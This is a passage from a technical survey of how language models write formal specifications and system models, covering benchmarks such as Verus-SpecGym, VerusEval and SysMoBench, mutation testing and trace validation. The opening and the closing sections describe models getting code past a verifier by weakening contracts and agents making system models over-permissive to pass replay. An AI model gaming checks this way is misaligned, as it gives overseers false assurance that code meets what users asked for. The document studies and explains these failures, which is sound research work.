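A model that writes both the contract and the code can satisfy a verifier by promising less. Whatever the code C and the conditions P and Q,

{P} C {true} and {false} C {Q}

both hold. The first contract guarantees nothing about the result. The second has a precondition that no input meets, so the code never has to deliver anything. Less extreme changes work in the same direction. If Q implies Q′, every program that satisfies {P} C {Q} also satisfies {P} C {Q′}, so loosening a postcondition can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. An automatic loop that revises the contract until the verifier accepts can therefore drift towards weak contracts, unless it has some other evidence of what the user wanted.

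In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) took such evidence from Codeforces, a programming contest website. They gave models 581 contest problems in English and asked for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, without any program. They then ran each postcondition on an average of 78 right and 55 wrong answers per problem, and each precondition on valid and invalid inputs. Many of these cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. A specification counts as correct only if it classifies every case as it should.

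Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, but many of their specifications didn't compile, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they understood the problems.

One problem asks for the whole numbers in a given range to be split into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the condition on each pair as "not both even". Every correct pair satisfies this condition, because two even numbers share the factor 2, but so do 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. For the numbers from 3 to 6, the postcondition allows exactly two pairings: the correct one, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, and an incorrect one, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. A verifier would accept a program that printed the incorrect pairing.

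In another problem, the program must choose four sticks from a list to form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex did not require the smallest value and accepted any rectangle that the sticks could make. Kimi K2.6 checked only that the answer had two pairs of equal lengths, not that the list contained those sticks.

Examples of right answers can't expose faults like these, because every right answer satisfies the weaker condition too. When Agarwal and colleagues used only valid inputs and right answers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 76.6%. Adding invalid inputs and wrong answers lowered its score to 57.8%.

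Models also wrote specifications that were too strict. For one geometry problem, Gemini wrote an overcomplicated postcondition that rejected valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved the same problem with a simpler one. Another problem guarantees that all but one of the given rectangles share a common point. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both omitted this guarantee from the precondition, and without it nobody could prove a correct program correct. These mistakes waste effort but don't let incorrect code pass verification.

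GPT-5.3-Codex usually understood the problems it specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues found that it wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 such problems, all of which have a single right answer for each input. Its results also varied. Over three runs, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems, but all three times for only 34.8%. Self-review was only a partial remedy, since the model approved 49 of 191 specifications that compiled but were wrong.

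### Checking the contract with tests

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on 110 small Dafny programs. The researchers removed the contracts and proofs from each program but left the code, an English comment and some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, then had to restore the missing parts. The verifier accepted the results for 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts. The researchers compared all 110 programs' contracts by hand with expert-written ones and found 106 (96.4%) logically equivalent.

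None of the other four had too weak a postcondition. One postcondition was too strong, because it required a search to return the first match when any match would do. Three preconditions allowed inputs that the description excluded, such as an empty array, but the code handled those inputs safely.

When Dafny verifies a call to a method, it uses the method's contract and ignores the code inside, so a test checked by the verifier is a test of the contract. In one attempt, Claude wrote two clauses for a search method: if the result is −1, the value is absent, and if the result is 0 or more, the value is at that position. The code satisfied both. One of the tests searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 and asserts that the result is 1. Dafny couldn't prove this because the contract also allowed results such as −2, which neither clause covers. The contract passed after a third clause required the result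 to be at least −1 and less than the length of the array.

When tests like these must also be verified, loosening the postcondition no longer helps a model get past the verifier, because it makes the tests harder to prove. Faria and colleagues examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts. In 7 of them, the code passed verification but the tests failed because a postcondition was weak or missing, and without the tests those contracts would have been accepted.

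Contracts that are too strong need a different kind of test. Faria and colleagues added statements that Dafny should be unable to prove, such as the claim that a search for 3 in the same list returns position 0. Position 3 is equally acceptable, so if Dafny can prove the claim, the contract is too strong. Claude corrected all four faulty contracts when given the results of these tests.

This task is easier than the one in Verus-SpecGym because the models could read working code. Prasetya and colleagues warn that a contract derived from new, possibly wrong code may record a bug as the intended behaviour. In their own benchmark, they therefore gave the models only an English description and a few examples, and asked them to write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions.

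The benchmark has 40 tasks, adapted from HumanEval so that models couldn't recall the answers. Prasetya and colleagues tried 24 models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected ten answers to each question. No model was right on every task. Models did better on preconditions, which were mostly simple, than on postconditions. The commercial models' wrong answers were often nearly right, and these models were slightly more likely than the open ones to reject correct results.

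The benchmark also shows that a specification can easily look better than it is. Prasetya and colleagues first judged the answers with 603 handwritten postcondition tests, which exercised every branch of the reference programs. They then planted small faults in those programs to generate wrong results. The larger test suite, with 1,662 more postcondition tests, exposed wrong answers that the handwritten tests had accepted.

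Prasetya and colleagues also describe two experiments from 2024 that show that it is much easier to write a true condition than a sufficient one. In the first, two small models wrote simple conditions on Python functions, such as "the result is not missing", and 99% were valid. In the second, Endres and colleagues asked larger models for full postconditions, and the models produced no correct one for about 39% of the programs.

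### Small puzzles and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short exercises, and models have improved quickly. In June 2024 the best model could supply proofs for 68% of a set of existing Dafny programs. By the time of the vericoding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%. In Faria and colleagues' study, GPT-4 succeeded on 34.5% of the programs within ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 on 96.4%. Laboratories have released stronger models since then, so these success rates are probably out of date, and the 27% for Lean shouldn't be taken as a limit.

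But better proof-writing doesn't repair a weak specification. The formula in LC0033 will accept the empty list from any model, no matter how capable. A stronger model might notice that the formula doesn't match the request and object, but only if it can see the request and someone has asked it to check. Progress on writing specifications matters more for premise 1, and there is less evidence of it. The wide gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models in Verus-SpecGym suggests there was plenty of room to improve.

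The puzzles' small size could bias the results in either direction. Contest problems often involve awkward mathematics, such as minimising P²/S, whereas a contract for a bank transfer is much simpler. Gemini's success rate in Verus-SpecGym fell from 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on some of the hardest. On the other hand, contest problems come with precise statements and years of wrong answers to test against, while most business software has neither. Agarwal and colleagues expect that specifications for large, multi-file projects may expose further weaknesses.

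Large programs also need many contracts. If each has a 96.4% chance of matching what an expert would write, and the errors are independent, twenty contracts have about a 48% chance (0.964²⁰) of all matching, and a 52% chance of at least one mismatch. The risk of a harmful fault would be lower than 52%, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and three of the four mismatches in Faria and colleagues' study were harmless with the code as written.

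## How to test whether a set of properties is complete

A verifier accepted code for all of these weak contracts, so finding the weakness requires a different check. Most such checks look for a wrong behaviour that every property allows, such as the transfer in the wrong direction that satisfies both of the bank's invariants. Finding one proves that the list of properties is too weak, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because every search method misses certain gaps.

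### Vacuous contracts

The cheapest check looks only at the contract, for a precondition that no input meets or a postcondition that every result meets.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this check and two stronger ones to contracts that language models had written. Four systems, using five models in total, produced 13,716 files ("artifacts") for 762 tasks. Each file was meant to hold a Rust program, a contract and a proof. Verus accepted 7,081 files that contained the required function. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

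To find vacuous contracts, Wang and colleagues asked Verus to prove either of two statements about the precondition P and the postcondition Q:

P ≡ false
Q ≡ true

The sign ≡ means the two sides agree for all inputs and results. A proof of either statement settles whether the set of properties is complete, without a test or a second contract.

Vacuous preconditions occur in practice. Houdini, a tool older than language models, generates many candidate conditions for a program from templates and deletes those that a verifier refutes. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, found that Houdini produced accepted contracts for 94% of 120 Java methods, more than any of the prompting methods they compared it with. But the verifier assumes preconditions are true and never refutes them, so Houdini keeps even those that contradict each other. In 91% of Houdini's accepted contracts that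 had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

The vacuity check misses any contract that is slightly stronger than an empty one. "The result is at least 0" is a poor postcondition for a maximum, but it passes because it is not true of every number. Wang and colleagues also test the postcondition without assuming the precondition. As a result, a contract that requires the amount n to be at least 0 and guarantees only that n is at least 0 passes too, although it places no condition on the result. The vacuity check flagged 104 of the 7,081 accepted files, while the three checks together flagged 3,790.

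### Wrong outputs

A stronger check is to run the postcondition on wrong answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did with contest problems. Every wrong answer it accepts shows a gap in the postcondition.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used this method on their own benchmark of 1,006 programming contest problems. They needed plausible wrong answers, so they had a model write five flawed versions of each program and kept those that passed some but not all tests. A second tool made small mechanical edits to the correct program. If these sources gave too few wrong answers, they altered correct answers directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong answers.

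A Verus postcondition is a logical formula, which a computer can't run directly. Xie and colleagues therefore built Post2Exe, which translates postconditions into ordinary Rust and could convert 85% of them. The rest included formulas with a "for every" or "there is" that ranges over an unlimited number of values, and people had to review those by hand.

Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong answer, even though their construction had included expert review. One belonged to a program that finds the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list and returns −1 twice if the value is absent. The postcondition did not require each number to be either −1 or a position in the list, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Faria and colleagues had found almost the same gap in a Dafny search method.

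Misu and colleagues use wrong outputs to score Java contracts. For each method, they take five correct outputs and alter each in up to five ways, for example by adding 1 to a number or replacing it with 0. They count a contract as adequate if it accepts at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejects at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Only 35.6% of 14,934 verified contracts met that standard.

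These scores can also guide repairs. Misu and colleagues gave them to coding agents as they worked, then judged the final contracts on tests the agents had not seen. On 120 tasks, the share of adequate contracts rose from 60% to 75% for OpenAI's Codex and from 52% to 62% for Claude Code. But the share of Claude Code's contracts that the verifier accepted fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

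Wang and colleagues measured what such tests miss. They started from contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to a reference and made 943 small changes, such as deleting a clause or tightening "at least 0" to "more than 0". They then ran each changed contract on right answers, wrong answers and invalid inputs.

| Change to the contract | Changes that the tests caught |
|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 391 of 394 |
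| Weaker precondition | 46 of 62 |
| Weaker postcondition | 334 of 415 |
| Stronger postcondition | 0 of 72 |

These are artificial edits, so the rates may not hold for the mistakes that models make, but the reasons for the misses apply more widely. In one task, the edit removed the requirement that N be more than 0. Every invalid input in the tests also broke another condition, such as the rule that the list have N elements, so the weakened contract still rejected them all. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing invalid inputs that each break a different condition, and wrong answers that each break a different guarantee.

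The last row has a zero because of where the right answers came from. Suppose a search program always returns the lowest position, and someone strengthens its contract to require the lowest. If the right answers all come from running that program, they all satisfy the stricter contract, so no test can show that the user would have accepted another position.

### Altered programs

In mutation testing, a tool adds a small fault to correct code, such as replacing + with −, and a verifier checks the altered program, or *mutant*, against the original contract. If the check fails, testers say the contract has "killed" the mutant. A surviving mutant may indicate behaviour that the contract doesn't specify.

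For example, the bank's two invariants catch a transfer that credits one account without debiting the other, but they miss a transfer that moves the money the wrong way and one that does nothing. If those are the three mutants, the invariants have a mutation score of 1/3.

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) uses this score to measure completeness in FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java programs. The paper compares the score with human judgement on 20 contracts. The eight that people considered complete scored 0.91 on average, and the twelve they considered incomplete scored 0.77. Complete contracts therefore tend to score higher, but an incomplete contract can still kill three-quarters of the mutants.

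Misu and colleagues looked more closely at how the score behaves. Their example is a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character alone. A model's contract for it has two faults. The precondition is too strong, because it excludes characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak, because it requires only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so turning "b" into "Q" is acceptable. They tried three contracts on 33 mutants:

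| Contract | Mutation score |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 |
| The model's faulty contract | 0.36 |
| A contract with an exact postcondition | 0.94 |

The ranking is right, but the numbers at both ends are odd. An empty contract can't exclude anything, so it should score 0. It gets 0.09 because the verifier could not prove a range check inside some of the altered code, and the score counts every failed proof as a kill. The exact postcondition stops at 0.94 because two of the mutants behave just like the original, so no correct contract could kill them. (Le-Cong and colleagues filter out most such mutants, and found only 3 among 232 that they inspected.)

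The score also gives little help with repairs. Removing the faulty precondition fixes one of the two faults but raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39, and that gain comes from another unproved range check. In a sample of 55 contracts, Misu and colleagues found that only 27% of the kills came from a postcondition that excluded the altered behaviour, while the rest came from timeouts and other proof failures. Even so, the mutation score correlated better with human ratings of these contracts (0.72) than Misu and colleagues' own measure did (0.45).

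Another problem is that the mutation score is calculated only for contracts that the original program satisfies. In FormalBench, the older model CodeLlama-34B has a perfect mutation score, but the verifier accepted only 0.1% of its contracts.

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) used wrong programs that an earlier version of ChatGPT had written for 164 Python exercises. Each program came with inputs known to reveal its fault, so they avoided mutants that behave like the original. In their task, NL2Contract, a model reads a function's name, signature and English description, but not its code, and writes a contract. They kept the contracts for which an automatic tool found no conflict with the correct program, then ran the tool with those contracts to look for the faults in the wrong programs.

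The tool caught 69% to 74% of the wrong programs with contracts from three models, including GPT-5. But only 13% to 30% of the contracts caught every wrong program for their exercise. That share rose to between 18% and 40% when Richter and Wehrheim supplied the revealing inputs, so some contracts were strong enough to expose all the faults, but the tool could not find the inputs.

In one of their examples, a function should return the largest prime factor of n, but an earlier method had produced a postcondition that only requires a divisor of n with no smaller factors of its own except 1. For 12, the right answer is 3, but this postcondition also accepts 2, so a program that returned the smallest prime factor would pass every time. The postcondition even accepts 1, because it doesn't require the result to be more than 1.

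Mutation produces only programs close to the one it starts from. If neither the bank's code nor its contract deals with repeated requests, the contract might kill every mutant of the transfer operation and still be incomplete.

### Comparison with a reference contract

Tests and mutants are only samples, but if someone has already written a trustworthy contract, a verifier can compare a new one with it for all inputs. Here, (P, Q) is the generated contract, (P₀, Q₀) is the reference contract, and ⇒ means "implies".

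| Implication | What it would mean if the implication were false |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The generated precondition excludes an input that the reference allows |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | The generated postcondition allows a result that the reference rejects |
| P ⇒ P₀ | The generated precondition allows an input that the reference excludes |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The generated postcondition rejects a result that the reference allows |

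Premise 2 requires the first two conditions. If they hold and a verifier has shown {P} C {Q}, then {P₀} C {Q₀} follows, so the code meets the reference. The other two conditions show whether the generated contract is stricter than the reference. If all four hold, the contracts are equivalent.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a function that receives a collection of lists and returns a shortest one. The generated contract requires the result to have the minimum length but not to belong to the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, the minimum length is 1, so the contract allows [9]. The reference rejects [9], so the second implication is false. The other three are true because the preconditions are the same and the generated postcondition only omits one of the reference's requirements.

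*VerusEval* calls a contract "sound" if it is at least as strong as the reference and "complete" if it is at least as weak. A contract weaker than the reference is therefore complete but unsound. Xie and colleagues, like Richter and Wehrheim, swap the two terms, so they would call the same contract sound but incomplete. A reader who compares completeness scores from these papers without checking the definitions will get the results backwards.

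The comparison flagged 3,765 of the 7,081 accepted files. The tests rejected 1,672 files (23.6%), and the comparison flagged all but six of those. Another 4,749 files passed every available test, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of them equivalent to their references. Of the accepted files, 42.3% passed the vacuity check, the tests and the comparison.

That last figure is an overly strict measure of whether a contract leaves something out, because the comparison also flags contracts that are stronger than the reference. Verus proved the first two implications for about 69% of the accepted files. If the references are right, the code in those files does everything it should.

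### Why a rejected proof is not a proved difference

A flag from the comparison means that Verus failed to prove an implication. The implication may still be true, because an automatic verifier can fail to prove a true statement when the proof needs an intermediate step that nobody has supplied.

An implication can also be false without making any practical difference. Suppose two contracts both require a number n to be at least 0. One guarantees that the result equals n, and the other that it equals |n|. Any program that satisfies one contract satisfies the other. But Wang and colleagues compare the postconditions on all inputs, including those that both preconditions exclude, and the postconditions differ for n = −3. They chose this comparison because it shows which clause is responsible, and they note that a version restricted to valid inputs would be more precise.

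Of the 3,790 flagged files, 44.7% (about 24% of all accepted files) have a concrete counterexample or a provably vacuous contract. Another 29% or so of accepted files have only a rejected proof against them, and nobody knows how many of those contracts differ from the reference in a way that matters.

Misu and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by attempting two proofs for each test case, one that the contract accepts the answer and one that the contract rejects it. They count the case only if one of the proofs succeeds. This is practical because the input and answer are fixed values. It is harder for a comparison over all inputs, where disproving an implication means finding a counterexample.

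### Errors in the reference

The comparison also depends on the reference being correct. Wang and colleagues used five signals, such as several models writing the same stronger contract, to select 61 of the 762 references for review. The reviewers labelled 36 as candidate defects. Twenty of these lacked a guarantee, seven contained an incorrect condition, six were vacuous, and three concerned a property that a Verus contract can't express. Because the 61 were chosen for looking suspicious, the proportion labelled as defects can't be used to estimate the rate across the whole benchmark.

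One of the defective references was for a function that finds the smallest element of an array. The reference did not require the result to be in the array, apparently because someone lost that condition when translating the contract from Dafny. Eleven accepted files, from five models, included the condition, and the comparison flagged all eleven as different from the reference. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, Verus proved ten of the eleven files equivalent to it.

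Vacuity checks can catch a bad reference that comparison alone would miss. Seventeen files had vacuous contracts that Verus proved equivalent to their references, so the references were vacuous too.

### Proving the code and the contract equivalent

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) try to do without a reference in *VeriEquivBench*. A verifier already proves that the code satisfies the contract. They add a proof in the other direction, that the contract allows only the result the code returns.

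Their example is a method Max(a, b) that correctly returns the larger of two numbers but guarantees only that the result is at least a. A short script picks an arbitrary number m, assumes that it satisfies the postcondition, runs the method and asks Dafny to prove that the two answers agree:

for all a, b and m: if m ≥ a, then m = Max(a, b)

This is false. If a is 3 and b is 5, then 4 satisfies the postcondition, but the method returns 5. The proof succeeds once the postcondition requires m to be at least as large as both a and b, and equal to one of them.

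Zeng and colleagues applied this test to three older collections of Dafny programs. The contracts passed for 76%, 61% and 43% of the programs. Of 50 sampled programs by experts, 14 failed, and Zeng and colleagues could repair only eight of those.

They treat these failures as evidence of poor specifications, and many probably are, but the test also rejects good ones. Suppose a user wants the position of a value in a list and doesn't mind which position if the value occurs twice. If the user searches for 3 in [3, 3], an exact contract allows both 0 and 1, but the program returns only one of them, so the proof fails. To pass, the contract would have to specify the position that this program happens to choose, which would make it too strong.

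### When the contract comes from the code

A more serious problem is that wrong code can be equivalent to a wrong contract. Take any program that always finishes, and let f(x) be the result it returns for input x. Now write the contract

result = f(x)

The program satisfies this contract, and the contract allows no other behaviour, so the two are equivalent whatever the program does. For example, a sorting function that always returns the empty list is equivalent to the contract "the result is the empty list". In the notation of the four premises, equivalence shows that R = K, but K may still lie outside W, the behaviour the user would accept.

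This happened in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. On their new set of problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs, 2.65% with four attempts per problem. They examined these pairs and found that many contained a simplified program that did not do what the problem asked.

Other techniques have the same weakness if they treat the generated program as correct. Suppose a sorting function wrongly removes duplicates, and a model reads the code and writes "no duplicates" into the contract. The contract is not vacuous, and it agrees with the tests if their expected outputs come from running the function. Mutation testing then counts a mutant that correctly keeps duplicates as a fault, and credits the contract for killing it.

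The benchmarks mostly avoid this because someone has checked their programs separately. Le-Cong and colleagues began with 966 Java programs, discarded those that failed existing tests, and inspected the rest by hand, leaving 700. Xie and colleagues submitted their programs to the contest websites, which judge them with hidden tests. A team that has just generated new code has no such assurance, so it can rely less on a high mutation score or a proof of equivalence than these researchers can.

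### Evidence from outside the code

To find out whether a contract captures what the user wants, the team needs information that doesn't come from the code. The simplest source is a set of examples from the user. Before seeing any code, someone at the bank can write down that moving 20 from (70, 30) should give (50, 50) and that (90, 10) would be wrong. A contract that rejects (50, 50) is too strong, and one that accepts (90, 10) is too weak. When there is no reference, Wang and colleagues suggest taking such cases from the task requirements or existing tests and giving the failures back to the model. Examples cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so they may miss repeated requests.

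It can help to have another person or model write a second contract from the original request, without seeing the code or the first contract. The four implications then show where the two contracts might differ. If one doesn't specify the balances after a failed transfer and the other requires them to stay the same, the team can ask the user whether a failed transfer must leave the balances unchanged. Similarly, the model in NL2Contract never sees the code that its contract will check.

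Agreement between the authors is weaker evidence than disagreement, since both may have misread an ambiguous request in the same way. This is a particular risk with language models, which are trained on much of the same text. The condition that the models shared about the smallest element of an array was correct, but Wang and colleagues still recommend adopting a shared condition only if the task requires it.

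The third source is the user's reaction to the contract. Most users can't read a formal postcondition, so Zeng and colleagues have a model translate it back into plain language. Someone who asked for the larger of two numbers should notice that "the method returns a number at least as large as a" doesn't mention b. The translation has to be literal, because if the model recognises the task and writes "returns the larger of the two numbers", the user can't see that the postcondition leaves out b.

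Zeng and colleagues tested the translation step with Grok 4 as the translator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and report a success rate of 83%. The judge was a model, so the test doesn't measure how often a person would notice a missing condition. People may also struggle to notice one when the list is long. In InfoQ's banking trial, reviewers given a list of twenty named invariants found no more departures from the design than reviewers without the list.

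## Comparing a running system with its model

A bank that spreads its accounts over several servers has to cope with late messages, crashed machines and overlapping requests, which a contract for a single function doesn't cover. Engineers usually describe such a system as a state machine and check invariants on that description. They have to measure separately whether the running code matches the description.

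A *system model* describes a system by listing the variables that make up its state, their starting values and the actions that lead from one state to another. Many engineers write system models in TLA+, a specification language designed by Leslie Lamport.

### Exploring the model and logging the code

A lock lets only one thread of a program use some shared data at a time. Suppose threads A and B share a lock, and the system model records whether each thread is "in" (holding the lock) or "out". The starting state is (out, out), and the invariant forbids (in, in).

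A *model checker* begins at the starting state, applies every action that the system model allows, and repeats this from each new state until no new ones appear. Here either thread can take the lock, which gives (in, out) or (out, in), and releasing it leads back to (out, out). The checker finds three reachable states, and none breaks the invariant. If the system model let a thread take the lock without checking that it was free, the checker would reach (in, in) in two steps and print those steps. The number of states grows very quickly as engineers add variables, so they often limit the number of threads or the length of the runs. TLC is the most widely used model checker for TLA+.

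Model checking never runs the code, but *trace validation* does. Engineers add logging statements to the real program, run it, and translate each log entry into the variables of the system model, much as a refinement mapping would. They then check whether the system model allows each step. If the log shows A releasing the lock but the system model has no step from (in, out) to (out, out), the program's behavior does not match the model.

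Let V be the set of behaviours that the system model allows. As before, R is what the running code can do, K is what keeps the invariants, and S is what the specification allows. A full model check establishes V ⊆ K. It covers sequences of events that no test has produced, but if the code differs from the system model, the result doesn't apply to the code. Trace validation tests whether a sample of R lies in V. It uses the real code but covers only recorded runs. It usually doesn't detect that V is far too large, because a system model that allowed everything would accept every log.

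If every run of the code lay in V, the two checks together would give

R ⊆ V ⊆ K

This would secure premises 3 and 4, but premise 2, K ⊆ S, would still need its own argument.

### What the comparison costs

In 2020, engineers at the database company MongoDB tried to compare code with system models in both directions. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes one failure and one success.

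The attempt at trace validation failed. MongoDB usually runs on three servers, one of which leads while the others copy its log of writes. A write is committed once a majority of servers have it. The engineers already had a system model of how the servers learn which writes are committed, and TLC had checked that no committed write is ever lost. Davis and a colleague collected traces from about 300 handwritten tests and a program that generates random operations and network failures.

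The traces never matched the system model, because in the real system the old leader steps down before the new one takes over, while the model treated both changes as one step. The engineers had made this simplification deliberately, but they could not correct for it in the script that translated the logs. They also needed a month to work out how to record a consistent snapshot of a program with many threads. They stopped after ten weeks, partly because most of the work would not transfer to the next system model.

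The successful attempt went the other way, from the system model to the code. MongoDB's database for mobile devices merged conflicting edits, and its engineers had recently rewritten the server's half in another language. Max Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating 21 merge rules from about 1,000 lines of C++ into TLA+. TLC crashed on one combination of edits because of an infinite recursion that was also in the C++ code. He then had TLC list all 4,913 possible behaviours for three participants who each make one edit to a three-element array, and he turned each behaviour into a unit test. These tests covered every branch of the merge code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of runs with a random testing tool.

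Hirschhorn copied the rules from the C++ code, so the generated tests could not expose a rule that was wrong in that code. The recursion came to light because it crashed the model checker, TLC. TLC also checked that all participants end up with the same data, so it could catch a wrong rule that made them disagree, but not one that gave them all the same wrong array.

According to *HoldSpec* (2026), Howard and colleagues found six bugs by validating traces of the Confidential Consortium Framework as part of its automated tests. They had the source code, and Davis notes that they worked for months to make the system models and the code match. *HoldSpec* has to test a payment service through its public interface, because the service belongs to another company and outsiders can't log its internal state.

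*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon's engineers checked ShardStore, a program that stores data for the S3 cloud service. They wrote small executable reference models in the same language as the real code. For example, the real index is a complicated structure on disk, and its reference model is a simple hash table. The engineers run both on the same random operations and compare the results, as Hughes did with a search tree and a sorted list. They use other methods to check crashes and concurrent operations. They report that this work kept 16 issues out of production, but they don't claim full verification. They also have to maintain the models as the software changes.

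### Language models that describe existing code

Language models could reduce the work of writing system models. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published at the ICLR 2026 conference, measures how well language models do this on eleven real systems. The systems range from a lock in the Asterinas operating system to the leader election in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. The language model receives the source code and a list of actions to include or leave out, then writes a system model in TLA+.

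This is the reverse of generating code from a specification, because the code already exists and the benchmark counts the system model as wrong when it disagrees with the code. The comparison is the same in both directions, so the benchmark can still show whether satisfying the invariants is good evidence that two descriptions match.

In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the benchmark's developers report newer results for eleven language models:

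| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the system model compiles | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime | Whether TLC can execute its actions without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | Whether it reproduces steps recorded from the real system | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | Whether it has the properties that experts listed | 16% to 81%, about 41% on average |

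The average scores for conformance and invariants are similar, but a single system model can score high on one and low on the other. In the 2025 experiments, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 translated the code of Etcd, a distributed database, into TLA+. The system model satisfied 92% of the invariants but had a conformance score of only 15%. TLC could not successfully execute a third of the system model's actions (a runtime score of 67%), so those actions could not break an invariant.

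The benchmark's "invariants" also include liveness properties, such as "every thread eventually releases the lock". Language models violated 42% of these but only 8% of the safety properties, which are what practitioners usually mean by "invariants".

### Reciting the textbook

Etcd uses Raft, a protocol by which several servers elect a leader and agree on one log of commands. When the benchmark's developers asked Claude for a system model of Etcd, it produced a polished-looking model that compiled and ran but was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd.

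Checking Raft's invariants can't reveal this substitution, because both the textbook protocol and Etcd are supposed to satisfy them. For the same reason, a team that asked for a program with Etcd's particular behaviour couldn't use the invariants to detect that it had received an ordinary implementation of Raft.

The SIGOPS article describes two more mistakes, both in a system model of ZooKeeper's elections written by Claude Sonnet. In the real code, a server that receives a second vote from the same peer discards the first. The system model kept both, so it could reach vote counts that never occur in ZooKeeper. The other mistake made the system model too strict. Each message carries its election round number, and a real server in round 1 that receives a message from round 2 moves to round 2 before processing it. The system model rejected any message from a later round, so it could not reproduce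 an ordinary election.

To locate such mistakes, the developers now cut each trace into single transitions, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. TLC checks whether the system model allows each transition, which gives a separate pass rate for each action. A mistake in one action no longer hides what happens in the rest of the trace. But an action that never occurred in the recorded runs gets no score, as happened with one kind of lock request in Asterinas.

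### A lock that stays locked

Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, extended SysMoBench to system models written in JavaScript. Four Claude models each described the Asterinas lock. Dubray replayed 28 transitions recorded from the real kernel and checked three invariants, including mutual exclusion:

| Language model | Recorded transitions reproduced | Invariants satisfied |
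|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 3 |
| Fable 5 | 14 of 28 | 3 of 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 28 | 3 of 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 28 | 3 of 3 |

Haiku's system model never left its starting state, so it satisfied every invariant, as the idle bank program does. It also reproduced six of the 28 transitions, because in those six a thread tries to take a lock that another thread holds, and the state doesn't change.

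In Fable's system model, releasing the lock had no effect during the replay, although it worked when the model ran from its own starting state. The release depended on an extra variable that the replay did not set, so the failure reflects the replay method as much as the lock. Dubray's next test is better evidence that the invariants can miss a lock that is never released. He changed the release action in a correct system model so that it did nothing, and the model still satisfied all three invariants, because two threads can't hold the lock at once if the first never releases it.

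The required format caused many of these errors because it made the language models write several connected components. When Dubray instead asked for one function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, all twenty attempts passed every check.

He also tested the replay itself with a deliberately too weak system model, in which taking the lock could make either thread its holder. The model passed all 28 transitions when the replay checked only that the recorded result was possible, but just 11 when the recorded result had to be the only possible one. The stricter check suits only scenarios with one right outcome.

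Etcd was much harder. None of twenty attempts in the simpler format passed every check. Checking invariants and comparing transitions each caught faults that the other missed. All five of Opus's attempts kept the invariants but got between 4 and 14 of the 97 recorded transitions wrong, mostly in the rules for voting. Four of Fable's five attempts reproduced all 97 transitions but broke an invariant, because a message could make a server mark log entries as committed that it did not yet have. No correct leader sends such a message, so none appeared in the traces, but the model checker tried one. The real Etcd code guards against this message, though one could argue that a specification needn't cover messages that the protocol forbids.

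Dubray then showed each language model its errors and allowed one rewrite. Six of the twenty attempts passed everything. In three of Sonnet's attempts, the rewrite broke behaviour that had been correct, and one of these fell from 95 transitions to 47. A team that rechecked only the reported failures would have missed this damage.

### Coding agents that use both checks

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later project by the SysMoBench team, combines the two checks. Its coding agents read a system's code and documents, write a system model with invariants, add logging to the code and validate the traces. The team says that Specula gets full conformance and invariant scores on the current SysMoBench tasks. This is a claim about its own tool on its own benchmark, but it suggests that the averages for language models working alone understate what agents can do with feedback.

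Agents need both trace replay and invariant checking because they tend to repair a system model by making it allow too much. In one case, an agent got every recorded run of a Raft system to replay by having a follower in the model always overwrite the end of its log when it received entries from its leader. But a delayed message could then delete a committed entry, which the model checker found by checking the invariant that servers agree on committed entries. The correct repair overwrites entries only when they conflict.

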